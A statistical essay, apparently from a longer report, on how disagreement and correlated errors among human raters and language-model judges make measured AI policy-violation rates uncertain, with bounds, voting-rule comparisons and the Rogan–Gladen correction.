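The reader knows p and κ but not π, a or b, so there are two equations for three unknowns. Every row of the following table satisfies both equations for the running example. The raters described by any row would on average produce the same four counts of 31, 19, 19 and 931.

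| True rate π | Sensitivity a | False-positive rate b |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 100% | 2.0% |
| 4% | 88% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 79% | 1.1% |
| 6% | 72% | 0.7% |
| 8.1% | 62% | 0% |

The true rate is highest if the raters raise no false alarms. Then b = 0, the first equation gives a = p/π, and the second becomes κ(1 − p)/p = (1 − π)/π. Solving for π gives the upper end of the range. The true rate is lowest if the raters miss nothing, so that a = 1, and the same steps give the lower end:

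lower end = κp / (1 − p + κp)

upper end = p / (p + κ(1 − p))

For p = 5% and κ = 0.60, the limits on the true rate π are 0.03/0.98 = 3.1% and 0.05/0.62 = 8.1%. The derivation excludes the case where raters flag compliant outputs more readily than violations, in which π would be above 90%.

When violations are rare, 1 − p is close to 1 and the range is roughly **κp to p/κ**, which a reader can calculate mentally. A 5% rate with a κ of 0.60 gives a range of 3% to 8.3%, and a 2% rate with a κ of 0.5 gives 1% to 4%. By p = 20%, the approximation's upper end is noticeably too high (33% instead of 29% when κ is 0.6), so it is better to use the full formulas.

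The 0.62 in the upper end is the agreement on violations from the running example. If neither rater raises false alarms, all of A's 50 flags are true violations, and B found 31 of them, or 62%. B's own 50 flags should then be about 62% of all violations, which gives a total of 81. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. The raters flagged 69 of the 81 violations between them and both missed the other 12, so the upper end is higher than the 6.9% obtained by counting every disputed output as a violation. The lower end hardly changes, because raters with a false-positive rate of 2% will both flag the same compliant output only once in 2,500.

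The two raters don't need to be equally good. If their error rates differ, the term (a − b)² becomes the product of the two raters' separate values of a − b, and the ends of the range stay where they are as long as the flag rates are equal. With unequal flag rates, an evaluator can use the counts directly:

upper end = (A's flag rate × B's flag rate) / share both flagged

lower end = 1 − (A's unflagged share × B's unflagged share) / share neither flagged

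In the audit of vision-language models, the main judge flagged 21 of 200 responses for official narrative and the experts' majority flagged 41, including 18 that the judge also flagged. If the judge and the majority are treated as two imperfect raters with independent errors, the true rate in that sample is between 8.8% and 23.9%. The judge's own rate of 10.5% is near the bottom of this range. For the impartiality questions in *Polistemics*, with a flag rate of 3.4% and a Fleiss' κ of 0.292, the range is about 1% to 11%. That study had three judges, and the full labels from three or more raters can be used to estimate the true rate as well as its range, as the section on correcting for judge error explains.

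These ranges apply only if every output has a true label. If a rule is so vague that some outputs have no true label, the relevant limits are those on the majority rate.

### If raters share errors

Two raters can make the same mistakes because they lack the same knowledge or overlook the same part of a rule. Suppose that 81 of the 931 outputs that neither rater flagged contain weapon instructions in slang that neither A nor B knows. If all 69 outputs that at least one rater flagged are also violations, the true rate is (69 + 81)/1,000 = 15%. Suppose instead that the rule exempts historical accounts, both raters missed the exemption, and all 69 flagged outputs are historical. The true rate is then zero. In both cases the counts are still 31, 19, 19 and 931, and κ is still 0.60.

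The same argument works for any true rate, because the counts record only the raters' decisions. Mattner and Mattner (2012), in *Confidence Bounds for the Sensitivity Lack of a Less Specific Diagnostic Test*, prove the general result for medical tests. If the errors of two tests may depend on each other in any way, every prevalence from 0% to 100% fits every possible table of joint results, including one with no disagreements.

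Their data show how much each assumption affects the range. A laboratory tested 256 stool samples for a toxin-producing gut bacterium, once directly and once after growing the bacterium in a culture. Both tests were positive for 22 samples, only the direct test for 4, only the culture test for 20, and neither for 210. The table compares the ranges these counts imply for the share of infected samples, ignoring sampling error. The first two ranges come from the calculations above, and the others from Mattner and Mattner's results.

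| Assumption about the two tests | Share infected |
|---|---|
| Right whenever they agree | 8.6% to 18.0% |
| Independent errors | 8.4% to 19.4% |
| Culture test raises no more false alarms than the direct test | 6.25% to 100% |
| None | 0% to 100% |

The laboratory could defend the assumption about false alarms, because the culture test applied the same chemical assay only to material already identified as the bacterium. The culture test had 16 more positive results than the direct test. If these cannot be extra false alarms, they must be extra infections found, so the true rate is at least 16/256, or 6.25%. The assumption sets no upper limit, because both tests may have missed any number of infections. It would set no limit for A and B, because they flag equally often.

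Most raters are somewhere between independent errors and complete freedom to err together, and an extension of the derivation covers the ground between. Let ρ be the correlation between the two raters' labels among outputs with the same true status, and suppose that it has the same value for violations and for compliant outputs. A label varies from output to output partly because true status varies and partly because raters err. κ then picks up all of the first part and a fraction ρ of the second:

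κp(1 − p) = S + ρ[p(1 − p) − S], where S = π(1 − π)(a − b)².

Solving for S gives the equation for independent errors again, with κ replaced by

(κ − ρ) / (1 − ρ).

So a reader can pick a value for ρ, reduce κ accordingly and use the same formulas for the range. For p = 5% and κ = 0.60:

| Correlation of errors ρ | Reduced κ | Range for π |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 3.1% to 8.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 2.6% to 9.5% |
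| 0.4 | 0.33 | 1.7% to 13.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.0% to 20.8% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0% to 100% |

In the last row, shared errors account for all of the agreement beyond chance. The raters respond in the same way to some feature of the outputs that is unrelated to whether the rule was broken.

Two sets of labels are not enough to measure ρ, because the calculation requires the true status of each output, but there are good reasons to doubt that ρ is zero. Obradović (2023), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, reviews the medical literature and calls the assumption of independent errors "generally untenable", for example when two tests use the same type of sample. He formalizes an alternative, the "tendency to wrongly agree", in which one test is more likely than not to repeat the other's mistakes. Two human raters with the same training and guidelines are in a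 similar position, and two runs of one language model are an extreme case. If two runs reach a κ of 0.95 and their errors correlate at 0.9, the reduced κ is 0.05/0.10 = 0.50. Two people with a κ of 0.60 and independent errors would give a narrower range of true rates than those two runs.

An evaluator who cannot assume that two raters' errors are independent needs information from outside their labels. Obradović uses such information to recalculate how many infections a widely used COVID-19 antigen test missed. In the final results of the study behind its emergency authorization, the test missed 15.4% of the infections that laboratory PCR tests detected. But PCR tests also miss infections. Assuming that they detect 90% of infections and never give a false positive, Obradović calculates that the antigen test missed between 20% and 23.9%, however the two tests' errors are related. The range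 is narrow because he took the accuracy of one test as known. An evaluator of violation rates could similarly estimate one rater's accuracy by comparing that rater's labels with more trustworthy reference labels.

### Comparison with sampling error

Reports often give a violation rate with only a 95% sampling interval to show its uncertainty. For a 5% rate from 1,000 outputs, that interval is 5% ± 1.4 points. The next table compares margins like this with the ranges of true rates that are possible when rater errors are independent.

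| Flag rate | Range if κ = 0.4 | Range if κ = 0.6 | Range if κ = 0.8 | Sampling margin, 1,000 outputs | Sampling margin, 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% to 2.5% | 0.6% to 1.7% | 0.8% to 1.2% | ±0.6 | ±0.2 |
| 5% | 2.1% to 11.6% | 3.1% to 8.1% | 4.0% to 6.2% | ±1.4 | ±0.4 |
| 10% | 4.3% to 21.7% | 6.3% to 15.6% | 8.2% to 12.2% | ±1.9 | ±0.6 |
| 20% | 9.1% to 38.5% | 13.0% to 29.4% | 16.7% to 23.8% | ±2.5 | ±0.8 |

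Labelling more outputs shrinks the sampling margins but not the range of true rates that a given κ allows. With 100,000 outputs, the margin at a flag rate of 5% falls to about ±0.14 points, so the evaluator would know precisely how often these raters flag outputs. But for κ = 0.6, the true rate could still be anywhere from 3.1% to 8.1%.

At p = 5% and κ = 0.6, the range from disagreement is wider than the sampling interval once the sample exceeds about 300 outputs. Beyond that, money is better spent on a clearer rule, better rater training or a set of reference labels than on more outputs. At the same rate with κ = 0.8, the range from disagreement becomes the wider one at about 1,600 outputs, so an evaluator with 1,000 outputs and two raters who agree this well should still collect more. For a 1% rate, the two ranges are about equally wide at 1,000 outputs even when κ is 0.6.

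In practice, sampling error and rater disagreement both contribute to the uncertainty. The κ in the running example has a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.72. Putting the lower value into the formulas widens the range for π to between 2.5% and 9.9%, without accounting for sampling error in the flag rate. Having both raters label more outputs removes this extra width, but the range narrows only to the limits for the true κ, not to a single rate.

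### Errors that cancel

The reported rate can be correct even when the range is wide. One row of the earlier table has a true rate of exactly 5%, with a sensitivity of 78.6% and a false-positive rate of 1.1%. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 are violations. Each rater misses about 11 of them and wrongly flags about 11 of the 950 compliant outputs. The two kinds of error cancel, so the raters report 5%.

Hence a κ of 0.60 is compatible with a perfectly accurate rate. Improving the raters can even make the rate less accurate. Suppose training raises their sensitivity from 78.6% to 95% and leaves their false alarms unchanged. κ rises from 0.60 to 0.76, but the flag rate rises to 5.8%, above the true rate, because there are no longer enough misses to offset the false alarms.

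The errors also cancel at only one true rate. If the same two raters, with the same error rates, labelled the outputs of a model that breaks the rule 1% of the time, they would report 1.9%. For a model that breaks it 20% of the time, they would report 16.6%. An evaluator who knows that errors cancelled in one test therefore can't count on them cancelling in the next, and the agreement figure doesn't show whether they did.

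### Agreement as a ceiling

People who build language software often describe agreement between human raters as the upper limit on a machine's performance, and course slides from UMass present this as the conventional view. Applied to violation rates, this would mean that a judge cannot match the truth better than people match each other, and that a percentage can be no more trustworthy than the κ reported with it. The second claim is false because errors that lower κ can cancel out in the percentage, and critics have also disputed the first.

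Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used a simulation to test whether agreement between annotators limits how well a model can perform. Each item had a single numerical feature, and the probability that each of two simulated annotators said "yes" rose smoothly with that feature. Both annotators labelled the same 100 test items, and each labelled half of another 1,000 items used to train a simple statistical model. Over 100 repetitions, the annotators' average κ with each other was 0.16, and the model's average κ with the annotators was about 0.35.

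The model did better because it had learned the tendency that the annotators shared and added no random errors, so comparing it with an annotator involves one set of random errors instead of two. If two equally good raters make independent errors and have a certain κ, each rater's labels correlate with the truth at √κ, whichever row of the earlier table applies. For A and B that is √0.60 = 0.77, and a perfect judge would show the same correlation with either of them. In the simulation, the same formula gives √0.16 = 0.40. The model's 0.35 is a little lower, as expected when both annotators' mistakes cluster on the same borderline items.

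Richie and colleagues then made the simulation less favourable to the model. They gave the annotators different thresholds for "yes", made the annotators more consistent, withheld from the model a second feature that the annotators used, and added noise to the model's answers. The model still agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other in 46 of 54 combinations of these settings. Different thresholds widened the gap, because the model learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. The model agreed less than the annotators did mostly when the withheld feature mattered a great deal or the model's answers were noisy. Richie and colleagues also cite a review by Boguslav and Cohen, which found 20 real systems in six papers that had exceeded human agreement.

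This settles the question for labels on individual items but is little help with rates. In the basic simulation, "yes" and "no" were equally common, so a judge that always picks the likelier label will report about the right share of each. When violations are rare, it may not. For example, with a flag rate of 10% and a κ of 0.4, two raters agree on 89.2% of outputs. A judge that never flags anything agrees with each rater on 90%, more than the raters agree with each other, yet it reports a violation rate of zero. Checking κ would catch this judge, since its κ with any rater is 0, but a judge that flags only the clearest cases could pass that check and still report far too low a rate.

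*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) extends the case against the ceiling by proving that a model's accuracy against combined human labels can serve as a lower bound on its accuracy against the truth. When that bound holds, measured accuracy does not overstate true accuracy. It cannot hold for a judge that repeats the raters' mistakes, because each repeated mistake is counted as correct. The medical studies that Obradović reviews found both understated and overstated accuracy. A test looks worse than it is if its errors are independent of those in the reference, and may look better than it is if the two tend to err on the same cases. The antigen test looked better than it was. Language models trained on human labels may have learned human mistakes, so an evaluator should not assume that measured accuracy is a lower bound.

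Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, argue against the opposite belief, that a κ of 0.8 guarantees good data. They simulated 3,000 items with known true labels in five categories, corrupted the labels to different degrees, and trained a neural network on the result. When the corruption was random, the network performed well even at low κ, and its answers matched the true labels better than the corrupted ones. When the simulated coders instead overused one category, the network learned to overuse it too, which made its measured performance better than its real performance. When the true pattern in the data was very strong, this happened only below a κ of about 0.55, but when the pattern was weak, it could happen above 0.8.

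They conclude that the form of disagreement matters more than its amount, and this is right for violation rates, with one change. Random errors are fairly harmless to a learning system, which can average them out over many examples, but they can bias a rate. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are violations, a true rate of 5%, and each of two raters mislabels a random 2% of all outputs, each rater produces 19 false alarms and misses one violation. Both report a rate of 6.8%, more than a third too high, with a κ of 0.69. Such errors raise a low rate because there are many more compliant outputs than violations to mislabel.

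Reidsma and Carletta also propose checking for patterns by testing whether the two coders' labels are related on the disputed items alone. This test needs at least three categories, because with a yes-or-no label the raters always give opposite answers on a disputed output, and the result is the same for every data set. An evaluator of violation rates can instead compare the two raters' flag rates and read the disputed outputs. But a habit that both raters share, such as flagging any mention of a weapon, will show up mostly in the outputs on which they agree, so a sample of those needs checking too.

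In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) compared conventional checks on trained annotators with a statistical model of crowdworkers' labels, using the task of labelling which sense of a word a sentence uses. They concluded that standard agreement measures are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for good labels. High agreement is not sufficient because raters can make the same errors. It is not necessary because combining labels from several raters can correct their individual errors. If seven people each have the sensitivity of 78.6% and false-positive rate of 1.1% from the example, and err independently, a majority vote catches 96% of violations with practically no false alarms, even though κ between any two of them is only 0.60.

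Agreement still limits how closely one rater's labels can track the truth. If two raters are equally good and their errors are independent, neither rater's labels can correlate with the truth at more than √κ, and the correlation is lower still if they share errors in the way described above. This limit does not apply to a majority vote, a trained judge or a violation rate. Low agreement does, however, limit which true rates an evaluator can rule out. With a flag rate of 5% and a κ of 0.3, the true rate could be 15% even if the raters' errors are independent, so an evaluator who wants to claim less than 10% needs better evidence than those two sets of labels. High agreement supports a narrower claim only to the extent that the evaluator can give reasons why the raters would not make the same mistakes.

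## Scoring the same outputs again with other judges and voting rules

An evaluator who has kept a model's outputs can have other judges label them to see how much the violation rate changes. This requires only extra judging, because the tested model doesn't have to answer again. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, did this for a suite that scores how well models follow a written policy, such as a financial regulation or a developer's own specification. Their main judge was Claude Opus 4.5. When judges from two other companies scored the stored answers, the ranking of the models stayed the same, but one model's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by as much as 0.22 between judges. Rhodes and Singer had set a limit of 0.05 for such changes, reasoning that a score that changes with the judge is measuring the judge. The changes exceeded this limit for most models, so they report the range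 across judges beside each score and base their claims on the ranking.

### Three judges and 5,000 responses

The Model Spec is OpenAI's published account of how its models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for places where the spec contradicts itself or leaves too much open. They drew random pairs from a list of more than 3,000 values and had language models write requests that set one value against the other. One request was for a paragraph, with no caveats, assuring a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Twelve models answered, and the researchers picked out the requests whose answers differed most.

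Five of the twelve were OpenAI models, which are meant to follow the Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged their responses. Each judge received the whole Model Spec, a request and a response, and answered "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous". Zhang and colleagues counted "non-compliant" and "ambiguous" as problems. Of the 5,000 responses, Claude flagged 48.1%, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Fleiss' κ among the three judges was 0.42. The first column of figures below is from the study, and the others are calculated from it and the three flag rates.

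| Pair of judges | Agreement | Both flag | Only the first flags | Only the second flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and o3 | 67.5% | 25.6% | 22.5% | 9.9% |
| Claude and Gemini | 72.4% | 28.5% | 19.6% | 8.0% |
| o3 and Gemini | 76.8% | 24.4% | 11.1% | 12.1% |

The flag rates of o3 and Gemini are one percentage point apart, but the two judges disagreed on 23% of the responses. An evaluator who scored the responses with o3, re-scored them with Gemini, and compared only the totals would have thought the second score confirmed the first.

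The judges flagged 40% of responses on average. With a κ of 0.42, the formula for independent errors gives a true rate between 22% and 61%. The sampling margin would be ±1.4 points if the 5,000 responses were independent. They are not fully independent, because several models answered the same request, but even with 1,000 independent responses the margin would be ±3 points.

The range of 22% to 61% is only an illustration, because the formula assumes judges with equal flag rates. The version for unequal rates gives 20% to 67% for Claude and o3, 25% to 62% for Claude and Gemini, and 22% to 53% for o3 and Gemini. If all three judges' errors were independent, the true rate would have to be in all three ranges, so between 25% and 53%. Judges can also err in opposite directions, and then the average depends on which judges are on the panel. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how models handle human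 rights, Grok, Gemini and the Arabic-language model Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged compliant responses, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Fanar's safety filter also made it refuse to judge many of the violating responses, which would leave them out of a rate based on its judgments.

The stress test used requests that were hard by design, so its 40% doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary ChatGPT use and isn't comparable with the results of OpenAI's own Model Spec Evals, which a later section discusses. The 40% also includes ambiguous verdicts, and counting a middle label can change a rate considerably. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), which tests whether models keep to a user's constraints while developing ideas, a judge labeled 450 of 9,393 checks "stretched" and 20 "violated". The failure rate is 5.0% if both labels count as failures and 0.2% if only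 "violated" does. The stress test's judges may have used their middle label much less, but a report that includes such a label in its rate should also give the split.

### Why the judges disagreed

In one disputed case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response supplied one. o3 passed it because nothing in it was false. Claude flagged it because leaving out two established theories conflicts with the Model Spec's requirement of factual accuracy. In another, a response explained how banks assess loans, using a made-up example. Claude passed it as educational, while o3 flagged it as financial advice without a disclaimer.

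Zhang and colleagues checked disagreements like these and concluded that most came from different readings of the Model Spec, not from oversights. They add that no judge was consistently strict or lenient. That is true of individual cases, but Claude flagged more responses than o3 overall. Claude flagged 22.5% of the responses when o3 did not, and the reverse was true for 9.9%.

The range of 22% to 61% does not cover this kind of disagreement, because it is calculated as if each response has a true label. A few rulings by OpenAI, for example on whether a curriculum may omit evolution, could change the rate by many percentage points.

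### An average that hardly moves

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), another study of published rules, seems more reassuring. It tested 16 models against rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Ahmed and colleagues argue that a developer's model should at least satisfy the developer's own rules according to the developer's own judge. On this test Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64, or violation rates of about 18%, 24% and 36%. When they instead averaged the verdicts of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the scores were "not very different".

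A developer's own judge was therefore not far from the middle of the three. The other two may still have been far apart, because judges that report 14%, 24% and 34% also average 24%. Ahmed and colleagues also chart how far each judge departs from the average under each set of rules, which is a better check than the average itself. In the stress test, Claude's rate is 8 points above the average, o3's is 4.5 points below, and Gemini's is 3.5 points below.

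Agreement between judges can also hide a problem. Under one rule in the Model Spec, the assistant should try to prevent imminent harm but avoid advice that could injure someone if carried out badly, offering a disclaimer and generic safety tips instead. Nearly all models scored poorly on this rule. Ahmed and colleagues read the judges' explanations and found a case in which the judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save the person's life. They blame both the wording of the rule and the judges' literal reading of it.

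Adding another judge that applied the rule just as literally would only have confirmed the low score. The CPR answers probably do break the rule as written, so a rate of literal compliance should count them as violations. But that rate would badly mislead a reader who took it as a measure of how often models endanger people.

### Flags from any judge, a majority or all

Once several judges have labelled the same outputs, the evaluator needs a voting rule to turn their labels into one rate. Take again the raters whose errors cancel at a true rate of 5%, with a sensitivity of 78.6%, a false-positive rate of 1.1% and independent errors. Panels of such judges would report:

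| Judges | Any judge flags | Majority flags | All flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.1% | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| 9 | 14% | 4.9% | 0.6% |

Adding judges can make the reported rate less accurate when a single judge's flag is enough to count a violation, because each new judge adds false alarms, and these soon outnumber real violations if violations are rare. The same can happen when all judges must agree, because each new judge may miss violations that the others caught. Of the rules compared here, only majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows.

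Zhang and colleagues don't report the response-level rates for the three voting rules, but we can calculate a range for each from their other figures. When three judges split on a response, two of the three pairs disagree. The pairs' disagreement rates add up to 83.2%, so the judges split on half that, or 41.6% of the responses. Combining this with the judges' flag rates shows that at least one judge flagged between 58% and 66% of the responses, a majority flagged between 30% and 46%, and all three flagged between 16% and 24%.

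The study reports how the voting rule affects results for whole scenarios. A scenario fails if all five OpenAI models give problematic responses. Among the scenarios on which those models' answers diverged most, 9.7% failed by majority vote and 49.4% failed if any judge's flag was enough. The gap is large because requiring five flagged responses compounds the difference between the rules. If the five responses were flagged independently, response-level rates of 63% and 87% would produce these figures. Under the lenient rule, the five flags can also come from different judges, so the 49.4% can include scenarios in which no single judge found fault with all five models.

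In *Privacy Washing* (Brackin, 2026), three language models read 293 pairs of statements from companies' privacy policies. Each pair consisted of a promise and a practice described elsewhere in the same policy, and the models decided whether the practice contradicted the promise. These labels have the same form as violation labels on AI outputs.

| Voting rule | Contradictions | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
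| All three judges | 12 | 4% |
| Majority | 32 | 11% |
| Any judge | about 60 | 20% |

Brackin reports the counts of 12 and 32. The 60 follows from the judges' separate flag rates of 6.5%, 13.0% and 16.4% and the 48 pairs on which they split. Google's judge had the lowest flag rate and voted against nearly half of the contradictions first confirmed by majority. A different third judge could easily have changed the count.

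Brackin calls the band from 12 to 32 pairs wider than the study's sampling intervals, but its own figures don't show this. The band is about 7 points wide, roughly the same as a 95% sampling interval around the majority's 11%. Across the 123 companies, the band runs from 6.5% to 12.2%, which is narrower than the sampling interval of 7.0% to 19.3%. For pairs, the band is wider than the sampling interval only if the any-judge rule is included, which widens the band to 16 points.

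Seven months later, Brackin repeated the analysis with judges from three Chinese developers and new models for extracting the statements. Under the original protocol, 13.0% of companies had a contradiction, compared with 12.2% the first time. This is decent evidence that the result does not depend on one particular panel, but weaker evidence that it is right, because nobody has checked the verdicts against independent experts. In a pilot on an earlier version, one human reviewer considered 45 of 71 pairs genuine contradictions, but a panel of the three models from the first analysis accepted only 14. The reviewer could be wrong, but the gap suggests that the judges may agree in rejecting real contradictions, which no voting rule can correct.

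An evaluator should choose the voting rule before seeing the results and report the rates under all three rules, since the labels already exist. The any-judge rule makes sense for finding outputs that a person will then read, but the rate it produces is hard to defend when violations are rare.

### Asking the same judge again

A simpler check is to run one judge twice on the same outputs. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, had four models judge 320 outputs from two simulated human-resources applications, 90 times each. The judges ran at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model's answers as repeatable as possible. On average, they agreed with their own earlier verdicts more than 99% of the time. The smallest judge, with 8 billion parameters, dropped to 88.6% on one rule that combined several conditions.

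The explanations were much less stable than the verdicts. When judges checked whether a text kept to a 200-word limit, a judge's most common word count appeared in only about 19% of its explanations on average, though its verdict almost never changed. A judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, and pass the text both times. The verdict therefore does not depend much on the count that is supposed to justify it. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for checks like word counts. Because the verdicts are so stable, running a judge 90 times at this setting gives hardly more information about the violation rate than running it once.

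Repeat runs do not always agree so well. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents break rules while persisting at office tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled 21 transcripts twice, and agreement ranged from 86% (three labels changed) to 100%, depending on the question. Repeating a few hundred labels is therefore worthwhile to see how much of the disagreement between judges is random, but near-perfect repeatability does not show that the labels are accurate.

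Changing how the evaluator asks the question can affect the verdict far more than repeating it. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) had six judges check the same 500 scenarios against 57 simplified rules from the Model Spec, shown one at a time or all together. Depending on the judge, verdicts changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, and the judge almost always flagged fewer violations of a rule when it saw the whole set. In one scenario, an assistant told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged this when it saw only the rule on regulated advice, but found no violation of any rule when it saw all 57.

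Judges may excuse serious violations when they read the whole set of rules, as Liao and colleagues worry, but judging one rule at a time can flag compliant outputs. Like the any-judge rule, it counts an output as a violation if any of the 57 verdicts is "yes". If each verdict had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 44% of fully compliant outputs would be flagged. The study has no reference labels, so it cannot show which method is more accurate, but it does show that their rates are not comparable. Judges saw the entire Model Spec in the stress test and one rule at a time in SpecEval, so the prompt alone could explain a difference between those studies' rates.

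### What more judges add

Suppose an evaluator averages the labels of k judges for each output, so that an output flagged by two of three judges gets 0.67. The reliability of this average is the correlation it would have with the average of another panel of the same size and quality. If every pair of judges has the same κ, it is

reliability = kκ / (1 + (k − 1)κ).

At the stress test's κ of 0.42, three judges have a reliability of 1.26/1.84 = 0.68, and nine have 3.78/4.36 = 0.87. If the judges' errors are independent, reliability is also the share of the variation in the average that comes from the outputs' true status. If the errors are correlated, that share is smaller, because some of the judges' agreement comes from shared mistakes. The last column below sets ρ, the correlation from the previous section, to 0.2.

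| Judges | Reliability | Share due to true status, ρ = 0 | Share due to true status, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 0.65 |

With correlated errors, a big panel becomes highly reproducible without becoming correspondingly accurate.

Even when judges err independently, adding more of them does not correct the average flag rate, though it does make it clearer which outputs are violations. If every judge wrongly flags 10% of compliant outputs, those false alarms inflate the average whether there are three judges or a hundred. A majority vote can remove them, but only where the judges err on different outputs.

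Recent measurements suggest that language models often make mistakes on the same items. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two answers and compared the choices with trusted labels. Their panel of ten judges consisted of five small open-weight models, each with two prompts. They express the correlation between judges' errors as an effective number of judges, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. This is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would vary as much as the panel's. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

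The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.56 on RewardBench, a general set of answer pairs, and 0.60 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set about safety. On both sets, the three judges together were worth about 1.4 independent judges. They come from different companies and were right 92% of the time on RewardBench, but they still tended to be wrong on the same pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, they were right 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

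*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports similar results for nine models from seven developers, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. By the formula, adding more judges like them could never raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Using only the best judge from each developer reduced the effective number to 1.9. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude and Gemini.

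Kohli also found that the best single judge matched or beat the panel on each of the three main datasets. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns labels for online shopping, the panel instead beat every one of its members, even though its 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a new family added more to the panel than a new prompt did.

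None of these correlations comes from judges deciding whether an output breaks a rule. Kohli's reference was the majority opinion of 100 people, and two thirds of the items came from the middle and upper thirds when ranked by human disagreement, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible minority readings. The correlations also can't be applied directly to the stress test. In the model of shared errors used here, ρ cannot be larger than κ, so three judges whose κ is 0.42 cannot have a ρ of 0.56. But even a ρ of 0.2 widens the range for the true rate from 22–61% to 15–71%.

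Correlation also affects the sampling margin, because three judges' labels on 1,000 outputs are not 3,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 answer pairs and tested whether the judges preferred one set of answers to the other. On one part of RewardBench, the difference was significant in 79% of the samples when the test treated every vote as independent, and in 52% when it treated each pair as one observation. For a violation rate, the evaluator should combine the judges' labels for each output, then calculate the margin from the number of outputs.

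Three judges from different developers are usually enough to reveal whether a rate depends heavily on the judge. After that, human labels on a small sample are likely to be more useful than verdicts from more models. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, uses both. It re-scored all responses with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had six people label a sample of 90 responses, two people for each. Its main judge agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other, with the two κ values less than 0.05 apart. A sample of 90 is too small to estimate error rates precisely, but the human labels can show whether the judges all miss the same violations, which another model's verdicts can't.

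## Correcting a violation rate for judge error

With human labels for a few hundred outputs, an evaluator can estimate how often a judge misses violations and how often it flags outputs that have none, then correct the violation rate. The methods in the first half of this section treat the human labels as correct.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It starts from the formula for the flag rate:

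p = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Collecting the terms in π gives p = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × π + (1 − specificity). Solving for π gives

π = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The corrected violation rate is the flag rate minus the false-positive rate, divided by the difference between how often the judge flags violations and how often it flags compliant outputs. If that difference is small, the judge can barely distinguish violations from compliant outputs, and dividing by it magnifies every error in the inputs.

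Suppose a judge flags 5% of 1,000 outputs. People have labelled another 250 outputs, 50 as violations and 200 as compliant. The judge flagged 40 of the 50 violations, so its sensitivity is 0.80. It also flagged 6 of the 200 compliant outputs, so its false positive rate is 0.03 and its specificity is 0.97. The corrected violation rate is (0.05 − 0.03)/(0.80 − 0.03) = 2.6%, about half the judge's 5%.

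All three inputs are estimates from samples. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt the estimator to language-model judges and give its approximate variance. With n test outputs, m₀ compliant references and m₁ violating references, it is

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + π² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)².

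In the example, the three terms in the bracket are 0.0000475, 0.0001380 and 0.0000022. Uncertainty about specificity therefore accounts for 74% of the variance, and uncertainty about sensitivity for about 1%. The standard error is 1.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from −0.9% to 6.1%. Cutting off the impossible negative values leaves 0% to 6.1%. Because the simple formula is unreliable in small samples, Lee and colleagues recommend a version that adds a few imaginary labels to each count, which gives an interval of 0% to 6.0%.

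Specificity matters so much because nearly all the outputs are compliant, and the evaluator has estimated the false-positive rate from only six false alarms. With three false alarms among the 200 compliant references, the corrected rate would have been 4.5%, and with nine it would have been 0.7%. Errors in sensitivity have a smaller effect. If the judge had caught 45 of the 50 violations instead of 40, the corrected rate would have been 2.3%, and if it had caught 35, the rate would have been 3.0%.

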